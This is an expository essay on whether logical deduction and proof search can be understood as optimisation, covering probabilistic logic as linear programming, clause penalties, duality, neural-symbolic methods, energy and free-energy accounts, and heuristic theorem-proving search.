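# Whether logical reasoning is a form of optimisation

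## Deduction, proof and the meanings of optimisation

Logical reasoning is drawing conclusions from statements that the reasoner already accepts. Optimisation, in its usual technical sense, is choosing the member of a collection that makes a certain quantity as large or as small as possible. Many theories of intelligence describe a mind as something that maximises a quantity. To cover the whole of a mind, such a theory must also cover logic and mathematics, and it isn't obvious that it can. Philosophers, logicians, computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence have each approached the question from their own perspective. No single text sets out the whole debate, and part of the disagreement arises because people use "optimisation" to mean quite different things.

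### Statements, rules and proofs

A statement is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "12 is even" but not "add 12". A set of statements entails another statement if, by logic alone, that statement must be true whenever everything in the set is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* uses this definition to explain the ordinary idea that one thing "follows from" others. Deduction starts from statements called premises and derives a statement they entail, called the conclusion.

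Entailment is a relation between statements, and it holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. To establish that it holds, a reasoner needs rules. An inference rule is a pattern: given statements of a certain shape, one may write down another of a certain shape. The best known is modus ponens, by which one may pass from "if A then B" and A to B. A proof, or derivation, is a finite list of lines in which every line is a premise, an axiom (a statement that anyone may write down without argument) or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Here is one with three lines:

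1. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even. (premise)
2. 12 is divisible by 4. (premise)
3. 12 is even. (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

Checking this takes no knowledge of numbers. A proof checker, a program that decides whether each step of a written proof obeys the rules, only has to compare the shapes of the lines. The rules determine which lines are allowed, but not which allowed line to write next. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a reasoner could have joined lines 1 and 2 with "and" instead of writing line 3, or could have passed from line 2 to "12 is divisible by 4 or the moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement follows from either of its halves.

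A system of rules is sound if the premises entail every conclusion it proves, so that no proof leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is complete if every conclusion the premises entail has a proof. Classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", has both properties. Kurt Gödel proved its completeness in 1930. A year later he proved his incompleteness theorem, which is about axioms rather than rules. It shows that no reasonable list of axioms is enough to prove exactly the true statements about the natural numbers. So the rules can prove everything that follows from a list of axioms even when some truths of arithmetic don't follow from that list.

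Philosophers disagree about how any of this bears on actual thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions. Some hold that formal languages display a structure already present in ordinary language. Frege and Leibniz, at least in part, thought that formal languages should replace ordinary language because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. Others treat a formal language as a mathematical model, much as a physicist might model real bodies as point masses. On this last view especially, what is true of proofs on paper need not be true of the reasoning that produced them.

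### What a machine can settle

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers every instance of it after finitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes an algorithm that partly solves the problem of whether a first-order statement is valid, meaning true under all interpretations. Since a machine can tell whether a string of characters is a proof, it can go through all strings in order of length and print the last line of each proof. Every valid statement eventually appears. A statement that is not valid never appears, but someone watching the printout cannot tell whether a missing statement will appear later. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in the 1930s that validity in first-order logic is undecidable, so no other algorithm can settle every case.

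Propositional logic is simpler because it treats whole statements as units and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A set of such statements is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the units makes all of them true together. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion are not satisfiable together, which gives another way to test entailment. In the three-line example, line 2 makes "12 is divisible by 4" true and line 1 then makes "12 is even" true, so the denial of "12 is even" cannot also be true. A proof that a set of statements cannot all be true is called a refutation.

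Satisfiability is decidable, because a machine can try every assignment, but the number of assignments doubles with each added unit. Ten units have 1,024 assignments, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists regard a problem as feasible, roughly, when the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and they call the class of such problems P. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates easily into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, making it the first problem shown to be so.

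Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. Such a problem can still have many easy instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modern solvers quickly handle many instances with millions of variables but fail on certain small ones.

### Three questions under one name

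Someone who asks whether logical reasoning is optimisation may be asking about entailment, that is, whether what follows from a set of premises is the solution to an optimisation problem. Entailment involves no reasoner and takes no time, so "12 is even" followed from its premises before anybody wrote the third line. To answer yes, one would have to produce an objective function, which is a rule that gives every candidate a number to be maximised or minimised, and show that the best candidates correspond to what the premises entail.

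The question may also be about proof search, the process of looking for a chain of deductive steps that ends in a given statement. This process takes time and effort, and it can run into dead ends. Two reasoners can arrive at the same three-line proof, one by going straight to it and the other by listing strings of characters in order of length until a proof turns up. Their results are identical in terms of entailment, even though their searches have almost nothing in common.

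The question may also be whether forming mathematical beliefs is a kind of optimisation and, if so, what is being optimised. Mathematical inference, meaning all the reasoning done in mathematics, includes deduction but also conjecture and estimates of plausibility, such as the widespread confidence that P and NP differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a simpler example, numbers of around 400 digits whose prime factors nobody knows or could at present expect to find with any combination of available machines and algorithms. The factors are definite, and trial division, which tests one possible divisor after another, would find them in principle. If all the factors of such a number are large, a sensible credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that the smallest ends in 7 is about one in four, since a large prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

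Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't require answering yes to the others. Someone could hold that entailment has the form of an optimum, but that people find proofs by habit, without trying to optimise any quantity. Someone could also hold that entailment maximises nothing, but that a mathematician searching for a proof is plainly trying to do something as well as possible.

### Four meanings of optimisation

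In applied mathematics the word has a settled meaning. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the standard problem like this:

minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and hᵢ(x) = 0 for i = 1, …, p.

Here x is what one has to choose, f₀ is the objective function, and the remaining conditions are constraints. An x that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the feasible set contains every such x. A feasible x is optimal if no other feasible x gives f₀ a lower value. (Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative.) One of their examples is choosing amounts of various foods to meet the requirement for every nutrient at the lowest total cost.

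Boyd and Vandenberghe also treat a case that matters for logic, the "feasibility problem", in which one wants any x that meets the constraints and has no further preference. They fit it into the standard form by setting f₀ equal to zero everywhere, which makes every feasible point equally good. By this convention, any task of finding something that meets fixed conditions is formally an optimisation problem, even though its objective function ranks no candidate above another. A reasoner optimises in the textbook sense if, for some stated objective function and feasible set, it produces a feasible candidate with the best value or close to it. The definition of the problem does not depend on how the reasoner arrives at that candidate.

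A measure of success, with no particular method in mind, is what Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, set out to supply. Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, starts from a preference ordering over possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually came about, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller this share, the smaller the target that the process hit. Optimisation power is the share turned into bits:

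optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the process scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so an outcome that only one possibility in a million could match scores about 20 bits.

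Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely without an optimiser. Where that is false, one replaces the count with a default probability distribution, and the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default. The result depends on which default is chosen. If the two best outcomes in the small case had a combined default probability of one half, reaching the second best would score 1 bit, though the outcome itself would be the same. Yudkowsky says that the figure is relative to a prior measure of this kind, and he offers it as an ideal standard that nobody can calculate exactly for most real problems.

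The measure depends only on the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers replacements that use the sizes of the differences, but finds faults in them. For example, one can be made arbitrarily low by adding a terrible outcome with zero probability. The measure also scores a single lucky draw as highly as a skilled choice, which is a reason to average over all the outcomes an action might have led to, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does when it defines the power of an action. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post were already arguing over whether a deterministic program that plays perfect checkers exerts any optimisation power. To count as an optimiser in this sense, a reasoner must reach a result that few alternatives would equal, by a given ordering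 and against a given default.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thought that talk of "optimisers" conflated two kinds of process. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, which produces one candidate after another and gradually settles on good ones. It can try any candidate, trying one doesn't change how good the next is, and only the final output matters. In control, a process follows only one path. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it can't try other courses to see where they lead. Each decision affects which later ones are available. The alternatives to a controller's path are therefore hypothetical, and an observer has to decide what they were before measuring how small a target the controller hit among them.

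Demski was answering an essay on machine learning that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possibilities using an objective they explicitly represent, which excludes thermostats. He wanted to keep both selection and control, and noted that they often occur together. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it chooses each move by selecting among many that it examines. A search algorithm performs selection, but a good one must also decide which candidate to examine next, and that decision resembles control because every examination uses computing time. Demski gives no formal definition. He tries several ways of drawing the distinction, including whether only the end result matters or every step does. He rejects that one because evolution by natural selection is clearly selection, yet looks more like the step-by-step case.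 He ends by saying that he is still somewhat confused. A reasoner is a selector if it generates alternatives, evaluates them and keeps the better ones, and a controller if it steers a single course towards a result, correcting as it goes.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without a separate optimiser. In Flint's definition, an optimising system is a whole physical system that tends to move from any point in a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

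Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It minimises (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. The slope of that function at 1 is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004; the program repeats the calculation until the slope is practically zero. Now let someone overwrite the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. This one works its way back to 1.41421… from the new value. (The basin has limits that Flint passes over: a negative value would lead the program to minus the square root of two, which minimises the same function, and an enormous one would send it off without limit.)

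Billiard balls in motion fail the test because nudging one in mid-course changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap keeps the water in a small region, but it also fails, because the system starts in the same set of configurations where it ends and has no tendency to put back a molecule that gets out. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes weakly. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier makes the system pass more strongly, because it can then recover from more kinds of disturbance. For Flint, then, the degree of optimisation depends on robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final outcome was.

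By this standard, a reasoner counts as optimising if it and whatever it is working on reach the same small set of results from many different starting points, and still reach them when someone interferes, for instance by altering a line in the middle of a derivation.

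## The view that deduction solves an optimisation problem

Taken literally, the claim that deduction is optimisation is about entailment. Given some premises and a possible conclusion, one can choose an objective function and a feasible set so that the optimal value determines whether the conclusion follows. This is provably true for propositional logic, and more than one such construction works. Most of the people who developed these constructions wanted practical methods for probability, operations research or machine learning, so the general argument for the view is a reconstruction from their results.

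### Weights on possible worlds

In 1854 George Boole asked what the probabilities of some statements imply about the probability of another. He regarded this probability logic as his most important contribution, according to Hooker's *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019). Boole improvised the algebra for each example. Theodore Hailperin later turned the problem into a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective function and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), several people independently rediscovered the problem before Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers. Many of them were building systems on rules that even the experts who supplied them weren't sure of.

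Nilsson starts with possible worlds, each a consistent assignment of true or false to the statements in question. Each world has a weight, which is the probability that it is the actual one. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, so a premise with a known probability becomes a linear constraint on the weights. Many sets of weights usually meet these constraints, so one linear program finds the lowest probability the conclusion can have and another finds the highest.

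Let p be "the bridge is closed" and q be "the bus is late", and suppose that p and "if p then q" each have probability 0.9. The conditional is the one used in propositional logic, which is false only when p is true and q is false.

| World | "If p then q" | Weight when P(q) is lowest | Weight when P(q) is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| p true, q false | false | 0.1 | 0.1 |
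| p false, q true | true | 0 | 0.1 |
| p false, q false | true | 0.1 | 0 |

The conditional fails in only one world, so that world must weigh 0.1. The two worlds where p is true weigh 0.9 together, which leaves 0.8 for the world where both are true. The premises don't determine how the two remaining worlds share the last 0.1. If the world where q is true gets none of it, P(q) is 0.8, and if that world gets all of it, P(q) is 0.9. Nilsson gives the general bounds:

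P(p) + P(if p then q) − 1 ≤ P(q) ≤ P(if p then q).

When both premises have probability 1, the two bounds meet at 1. All the weight has to go on the world where p and q are both true, and the result is modus ponens. The same holds for any finite set of propositional premises. If they are all certain, only worlds in which every premise is true can carry weight. A conclusion that is true in all of those worlds has a minimum probability of 1. If it is false in even one of them, all the weight can go there and the minimum is 0. The minimum never falls in between, so it is an exact test for entailment. (Contradictory premises leave no feasible weights at all, which fits the logical convention that they entail everything.)

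Unlike certain premises, near-certain ones have uncertainties that add up. A conclusion that follows from two premises with probability 0.99 each has a probability of at least 0.98, but if it depends on a hundred such premises, its guaranteed minimum can be zero. In an example from Hooker, A has probability 0.9, "if A then B" has 0.8 and "if B then C" has 0.4. The three propositions A, B and C give eight possible worlds, and the probability of C can be anything from 0.1 to 0.4.

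Aristotle's syllogisms also fit this format. Norman (2014), in *Aristotle's Logic Computed by Parametric Probability and Linear Optimization*, assigns an unknown probability to each of the eight combinations of three terms and translates each premise into a constraint. "All B are A" becomes the requirement that B-without-A has probability zero, and "all C are B" that C-without-B does. Anything that is C but not A is either B or not B, and the constraints give both cases probability zero. The maximum probability of C-without-A is therefore zero, so all C are A. The minimum probability of C-with-A is also zero, because the premises allow there to be no C. The premises therefore don't imply that some C are A, and Norman's method avoids the traditional fallacy of assuming that they do.

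Nilsson describes how to get a single number when the premises give only a range, by choosing the permitted weights with maximum entropy. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. In the bus example, this method splits the undetermined 0.1 equally and makes P(q) 0.85. This is optimisation in the full textbook sense, with an objective function that ranks every candidate. But the premises entail only that P(q) lies between 0.8 and 0.9, not that it is 0.85.

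### Broken clauses as penalties

Another reduction doesn't use probabilities. A clause is a statement that joins simple statements, or their denials, with "or". Any propositional premises can be rewritten as a list of clauses; "if p then q", for example, becomes "not p, or q". An assignment of true and false to the simple statements gets one penalty point for each clause it makes false. The total penalty is an objective function to minimise, and its minimum is zero exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's denial are not satisfiable together, which is when their minimum penalty is above zero.

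To test whether q follows from p and "if p then q", one takes the clauses p, "not p, or q" and "not q". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the penalty is

(1 − p) + p(1 − q) + q.

The penalty is 2 when p is false and q is true, and 1 for the other three assignments. The minimum is 1, so q follows. The penalty for testing whether p follows from q and "if p then q" is (1 − q) + p(1 − q) + p, which is zero when p is false and q is true. So p does not follow, and the minimising assignment is a counterexample in which the bus is late although the bridge is open.

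Boyd and Vandenberghe's convention of an objective function that is zero everywhere would make the claim about deduction trivially true. The penalty gives the claim more content because it ranks assignments, but deduction makes little use of the ranking. The conclusion follows just as strongly when the minimum is 1 as when it is 7.

### Proofs as solutions

So far, the optimum has provided only a yes-or-no answer, but people who reason deductively generally want a proof. In some cases, the solution to an optimisation problem is itself a proof, which is the best evidence for the literal view.

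Clauses can be written as inequalities as well as penalties. "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, and "x₁, or not x₃" becomes x₁ − x₃ ≥ 0. When one clause contains a simple statement and another contains its negation, a rule of inference called resolution combines the two clauses and drops that statement, which here gives "x₁ or x₂". Hooker derives the same result arithmetically by adding half of each inequality to half of x₂ ≥ 0, which gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ ½. Since the variables are whole numbers, the right-hand side can be rounded up to 1, and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is the clause "x₁ or x₂". Optimisers call this inequality a cutting plane, and they use such inequalities to solve problems in whole numbers. Václav Chvátal proved that repeated combining and rounding yields every valid inequality between 0–1 variables, and Hooker finds that a resolution procedure is central to Chvátal's proof.

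Without the rounding, the relevant theorem is Farkas' lemma. It concerns a list of linear inequalities that may have no solution in real numbers. If there is no solution, the lemma guarantees that one can multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers, none of them negative, and add them up to get an absurdity such as 0 ≥ 1. The multipliers are a proof of impossibility that anyone can check by arithmetic. For the bus example with q denied, the inequalities are

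p ≥ 1, q − p ≥ 0 and −q ≥ 0.

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 1. In logical terms, this refutes the premises together with "not q", and so proves q from the premises.

One can find the multipliers by optimising. If every inequality may fall short by up to s, finding the smallest possible s is a linear program. The best choice is p = ⅔ and q = ⅓, which leaves each inequality short by ⅓. The multipliers are the unknowns in a second linear program, called the dual. They must add up to 1 and cancel p and q from the sum, and the aim is to make the right-hand side of the sum as large as possible. The best choice is ⅓ for each, which gives 0 ≥ ⅓. The two optimal values agree, as they always do for linear programs that have an optimal solution. The solution to the dual is therefore a proof that the shortfall cannot be smaller than ⅓.

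Hooker traces this insight to Robert Jeroslow, who had studied formal logic before he turned to optimisation. Jeroslow showed that when a particular kind of unsatisfiable logic problem is written as a linear program, the dual solution encodes a refutation in a well-known system of inference. Hooker generalises this result with what he calls the inference dual. If the original problem is to minimise f(x) under certain constraints, the inference dual is to find a proof, in a specified system of inference, that derives f(x) ≥ v from those constraints for the largest possible v. Hooker says that every optimisation dual he knows of is a problem of this type, and that the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value when the system of inference is complete.

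This supports the literal view that deduction is a kind of optimisation. But Hooker describes duals as problems in logical inference, so one could as easily conclude that optimisation is a kind of deduction. The objective also applies to the whole search for a best bound, and doesn't make any single step of the proof a maximisation.

Linear inequalities are also too weak to catch every contradiction. Setting p and q to ½ satisfies the inequalities for all four clauses that pair "p" or "not p" with "q" or "not q", even though no assignment of true and false makes all four clauses true. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) describes how linear programming quickly decides whether a system of inequalities has a solution, but loses most of ordinary propositional reasoning and keeps only a handful of chosen inequalities.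 Weights on worlds capture propositional logic exactly but need a great many unknowns.

Sum-of-squares proofs lie between the two. They use the fact that a square is never negative. To refute x² − 4x + 5 ≤ 0, for example, one rewrites the left-hand side as (x − 2)² + 1, which is at least 1 for every real x. For a larger system, one looks for a combination of squares and the given constraints that always equals −1, even though every term in it would be at least zero if the constraints held. If the degree of the polynomials is limited, finding such a combination is another convex optimisation problem, a semidefinite program. The equation x² = x restricts a variable to 0 or 1, so the method also applies to propositional logic. A high enough degree always suffices there, but the optimisation problem grows rapidly as the degree rises.

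### Searching for counterexamples by gradient

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a looser version of the penalty method from machine learning, in which statements can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Neural networks compute the values of simple statements, such as "this picture shows an 8", and arithmetic operations stand in for "and", "or" and "not". Training adjusts the networks to maximise the combined truth value of a set of formulas, called the knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues compare this to weighted MaxSAT, the problem of finding a truth assignment that maximises the total weight of the satisfied clauses.

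They then define what it means for a formula to follow from the knowledge base. They pick a threshold, 0.95 in their worked example, and treat any truth value at or above it as true. A formula follows if it reaches the threshold under every setting of the networks in which the knowledge base also reaches it. Nobody can check infinitely many settings, so they consider two shortcuts. The first, "querying after learning", is to train the system several times and look at the formula's truth value in the best settings found. The second, "refutation", is to search for a counterexample by minimising the formula's truth value plus a penalty that applies whenever the knowledge base falls below the threshold.

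The test case is whether "A or B" entails A, which it doesn't, since B might be true alone. The truth value of "A or B" is computed as a + b − ab, where a and b are the values of A and B, and both start at zero. The slope is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b, so the two values rise together until both reach 1. All ten training runs ended there. Because A is true at that point, querying after learning wrongly accepts the inference, even though each run found a true maximum. There are infinitely many other maxima, including the one where B is true and A is false. Under refutation, the objective also favours lower values of A, and the optimiser ended at exactly that counterexample.

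Refutation here depends on having the right objective and on reaching its lowest point. The exact penalty jumps from one value to another, leaving no slope to follow, so Badreddine and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. When the search finds no counterexample, they assume that the formula follows, but the optimiser may have missed one because it was stuck in a local minimum. In a separate experiment, in which the system learned to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs, about one run in five was stuck in a local optimum from the start. That experiment tested learning rather than deduction, but it used the same general kind of optimiser.

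Even a perfect optimiser wouldn't quite recover deduction. Reading "if p then q" as "not p, or q", with the same arithmetic for "or" and 1 − p for "not p", gives it a truth value of 1 − p + pq. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.948, the conditional comes to about 0.951. Both premises then reach the threshold but the conclusion, q, doesn't, so modus ponens fails. The shortfall is slight in a single step but grows over longer chains of inference.

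The system gains a way of coping with contradictions. Another of its knowledge bases describes 14 people, their friendships, and who smokes and who has cancer. It includes the rule that everyone who smokes has cancer, but also a smoker without cancer. In classical logic these premises entail everything, including that nobody smokes. Logic Tensor Networks instead find a compromise that satisfies the formulas as well as it can. The compromise slightly alters some of the stated facts and only partly satisfies a rule that smoking spreads between friends. This may well be closer to what a sensible person does with conflicting information, but it isn't deduction. Someone reasoning deductively from contradictory premises has no best fit to aim for and has to give up a premise before going on.

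### Energy and free energy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a broader claim, covering every kind of reasoning, in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposes an intelligent agent that reasons by minimising an energy function, which gives a low number to things that fit together and a high number to things that don't. This is equivalent to satisfying constraints. The agent searches for actions, and for values of things it can't observe, that lower the energy. It follows gradients where the quantities vary smoothly and uses other search methods where the choices are discrete. LeCun has since defended the idea in interviews, contrasting it with language models that use a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word they produce.

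The clause penalty is already an energy function in this sense, so for propositional logic LeCun's claim can be made exactly true. But somebody wrote that penalty down from the premises, whereas LeCun wants agents to learn most of what they know about the world from data. Nothing guarantees that a learned energy function will be lowest at exactly the assignments that satisfy the premises. If it is even slightly wrong, minimising it perfectly can lead to a conclusion that doesn't follow. LeCun's paper also can't show that deduction works this way in people or in existing programs, because it only proposes a design.

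Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, has long argued that the brain minimises a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity is higher when an agent's beliefs explain its observations poorly or differ greatly from its earlier beliefs. It is lowest when the beliefs are exactly those Bayes' rule would give, so minimising it turns the Bayesian calculation, which is often too hard to do exactly, into an optimisation problem. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, extend this account to reasoning, which they take to mean selecting the best explanation for a set of observations.

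Friston and colleagues test the idea on a simulated game with three coloured balls. The agent can see a ball's colour only by looking at it, and has to work out which colour is the correct choice. It starts with 81 possible rules. Under the true rule, the correct colour is that of the left ball if the centre ball is red, the centre ball if it is green, and the right ball if it is blue. The agent chooses where to look and what to guess partly according to how much it expects to learn, and it commits to a rule once the odds in favour of that rule exceed about nine million to one. Over 64 games it needed 19.4 trials on average, compared with 28.5 when it placed no value on learning about the rules. When it placed no value on information of any kind, it failed to find the rule in about half the games.

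In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to the wrong rule after six trials, despite the demanding threshold. Friston and colleagues remark that there is always some possibility of jumping to conclusions. They describe the agent's reasoning as inductive, and inductive reasoning carries this risk because it goes beyond the evidence, whereas a valid deduction from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about how an agent might discover a rule, but little about whether drawing the consequences of a rule is optimisation.

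Bayesian updating and deduction coincide in the limiting case where every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty. A single failed prediction then reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero, so Bayes' rule only eliminates hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, and eliminating them this way is deduction. Nilsson's probabilities likewise reduce to logic when there is no uncertainty.

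### The cost of finding a minimum and proving it

The exact reductions can produce very large optimisation problems. The number of worlds can grow as fast as the number of truth assignments, so 30 unrelated statements require about a billion weights. Nilsson concedes that practical problems are usually much too large to solve directly. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* reports that deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete even in cases where ordinary satisfiability is easy, so replacing true and false with probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard.

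Solvers use column generation to avoid listing every world. They start with a few worlds, solve that small linear program, and then look for another world that would improve the answer. A best answer never needs more worlds than there are constraints, so four of the eight are enough in Hooker's three-premise example. But to find the next world, the solver has to search for the truth assignment with the best total score, given a score for each statement. This logical search is now a step within the optimisation, and in general it is at least as hard as satisfiability.

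Boros and Lee (2021), in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*, shrink one version of the problem much further. Their linear program is equivalent to Hailperin's, but its number of dimensions grows only with the square of the number of events. They also connect Hailperin's model to the cut polytope, a geometric shape over which optimising is NP-hard in general, so having fewer dimensions does not guarantee that the problem is easy.

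Another objection is that some deduction must come before the optimisation. Nilsson lists the worlds by assigning true or false to one statement at a time and discarding any combination that has become inconsistent. For p, "if p then q" and q, he discards, among others, the combination in which the first two are true and q is false. Rejecting that combination already means accepting modus ponens. A defender of the reduction can reply that in propositional logic one need only list the possible truth values of the simple statements and calculate those of the compound statements. This takes no inference beyond looking up the meanings of "if" and "or".

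The reply doesn't extend to first-order logic, where "all" and "some" may range over infinitely many things. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) points out that Nilsson's procedure may never reach the point of setting up its equations there. The procedure lacks even the one-sided guarantee that comes with listing proofs by machine, and it gives no partial results if stopped early. Hooker describes a better method, which Jeroslow proposed. Jacques Herbrand proved that if a first-order formula is unsatisfiable, some finite set of its instances is too. A solver can therefore add instances gradually and test each batch as a propositional problem, but there can be no general limit on how long to continue, because first-order validity is undecidable.

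Even when a problem is finite, finding a minimum doesn't prove that it is one. In Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), a collection of workshop papers, Martin Gebser illustrates this with the task of finding the cheapest round trip through six German cities. A solver that has found the cheapest trip, which costs 13, may have to go on searching to prove that no trip is cheaper. If the only lower bound is 0, because costs can't be negative, it has to rule out every cost from 0 to 12. Adding up the cheapest link out of each city shows that no trip can cost less than 10, which leaves only 10 to 12 to rule out. Gebser warns that when such lower bounds are too loose, proving optimality can become practically impossible.

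For deduction, this difficulty arises exactly when the conclusion follows. A counterexample is quick to check, because it is an assignment with penalty zero, which must be the minimum since penalties are never negative. Finding an assignment with penalty 1 does not show that 1 is the minimum, since another assignment might reach zero. To rule this out, the solver must either go through all the assignments or find an argument that excludes them together, and such an argument is a refutation of the premises together with the denial of the conclusion.

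## The view that finding a proof is goal-directed search

A reasoner who wants to prove a conclusion has to pick a few useful steps out of a vast number of permitted ones, and can do this well or badly, whether or not entailment itself maximises anything. On the view that proof search is optimisation, the reasoner has a goal and tries to reach it with as little effort as possible. The people who built theorem provers mostly took this view for granted, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument for it from how their programs work and how well they perform.

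### States, moves and plans

In artificial intelligence, a search problem consists of states, moves that lead from one state to another, and a target. Bonacina describes proving in these terms in *A taxonomy of theorem-proving strategies*. In forward search, a state is the set of statements derived so far, a move applies an inference rule to some of them and adds the result, and the target is any set that contains the conclusion. Many provers work by refutation, so they aim for a contradiction instead. In backward search, a state is a list of open goals, the statements the prover has yet to prove. A move replaces one goal with others that would together establish it, and the target is an empty list.

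In the bus example, forward search starts from "the bridge is closed" and "if the bridge is closed, the bus is late", and derives "the bus is late". Backward search starts from the goal "the bus is late", finds a conditional that ends in it, and replaces the goal with "the bridge is closed", which is a premise. With two premises, the prover has few steps to choose from, but a prover that has derived 1,000 statements has about half a million pairs to which it could apply a two-premise rule.

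Bonacina separates the inference rules from what she calls the search plan. The plan determines which rule to apply, which premises to apply it to, and when to stop, so the rules and plan together determine exactly one derivation. A plan is fair if it eventually produces a proof whenever one exists. Listing all strings of characters in order of length is fair but impractical. A good plan needs less computation, and a reasoner can try to minimise the amount needed.

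### Estimating which step is worth taking

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, often called the first artificial intelligence program, in 1956. It tried to prove propositional theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* by working backwards. To prove B, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "if A then B" and made A its new goal. To prove "if A then C", it could look for "if A then B" and make "if B then C" the new goal. It used rough tests of similarity to choose which earlier theorems to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted its method with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which systematically writes out all possible proofs.

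The logician Hao Wang soon showed that these theorems didn't need such guesswork. In 1960 he reported a program that had proved all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in the book's early chapters in a few minutes of computing. Wang's method takes the goal apart one "and", "or" or "if" at a time. None of these steps can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, so the program never has to go back and try something else, though it can still take exponentially long. But in first-order logic, a prover has to choose which objects to apply an "all" statement to, and there may be infinitely many. The search view therefore fits first-order deduction much better than propositional deduction.

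Route-finding programs already had a more precise way of using estimates. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the method now known as A*. It gives each partial route n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining. The program always extends the partial route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates, the first complete route it selects is a shortest one.

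Robert Kowalski's *Search Strategies for Theorem-Proving* (1969) extended this method to proofs. An inference often needs several premises, so a derivation, unlike a route between two places, is usually not a single path. Kowalski defined graphs in which sets of statements, as well as single statements, have successors, and proved that the main theorems about route-finding still hold for these graphs.

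His example uses resolution, which cancels a statement in one clause against its denial in another. The goal is to derive the empty clause, which has no parts and is therefore a contradiction. Here g can be the level of a clause, with premises at level 0 and each derived clause one level above its highest parent. The estimate h can be the number of parts in the clause. A resolution step removes at most one part of a given clause, so a clause with three parts at level 2 can't lead to a contradiction before level 5. This bound can fail in first-order logic, where a step sometimes makes two parts identical, which shortens the clause further. The estimate is crude, because a short clause may be far from a contradiction, but it never overestimates as long as the bound holds.

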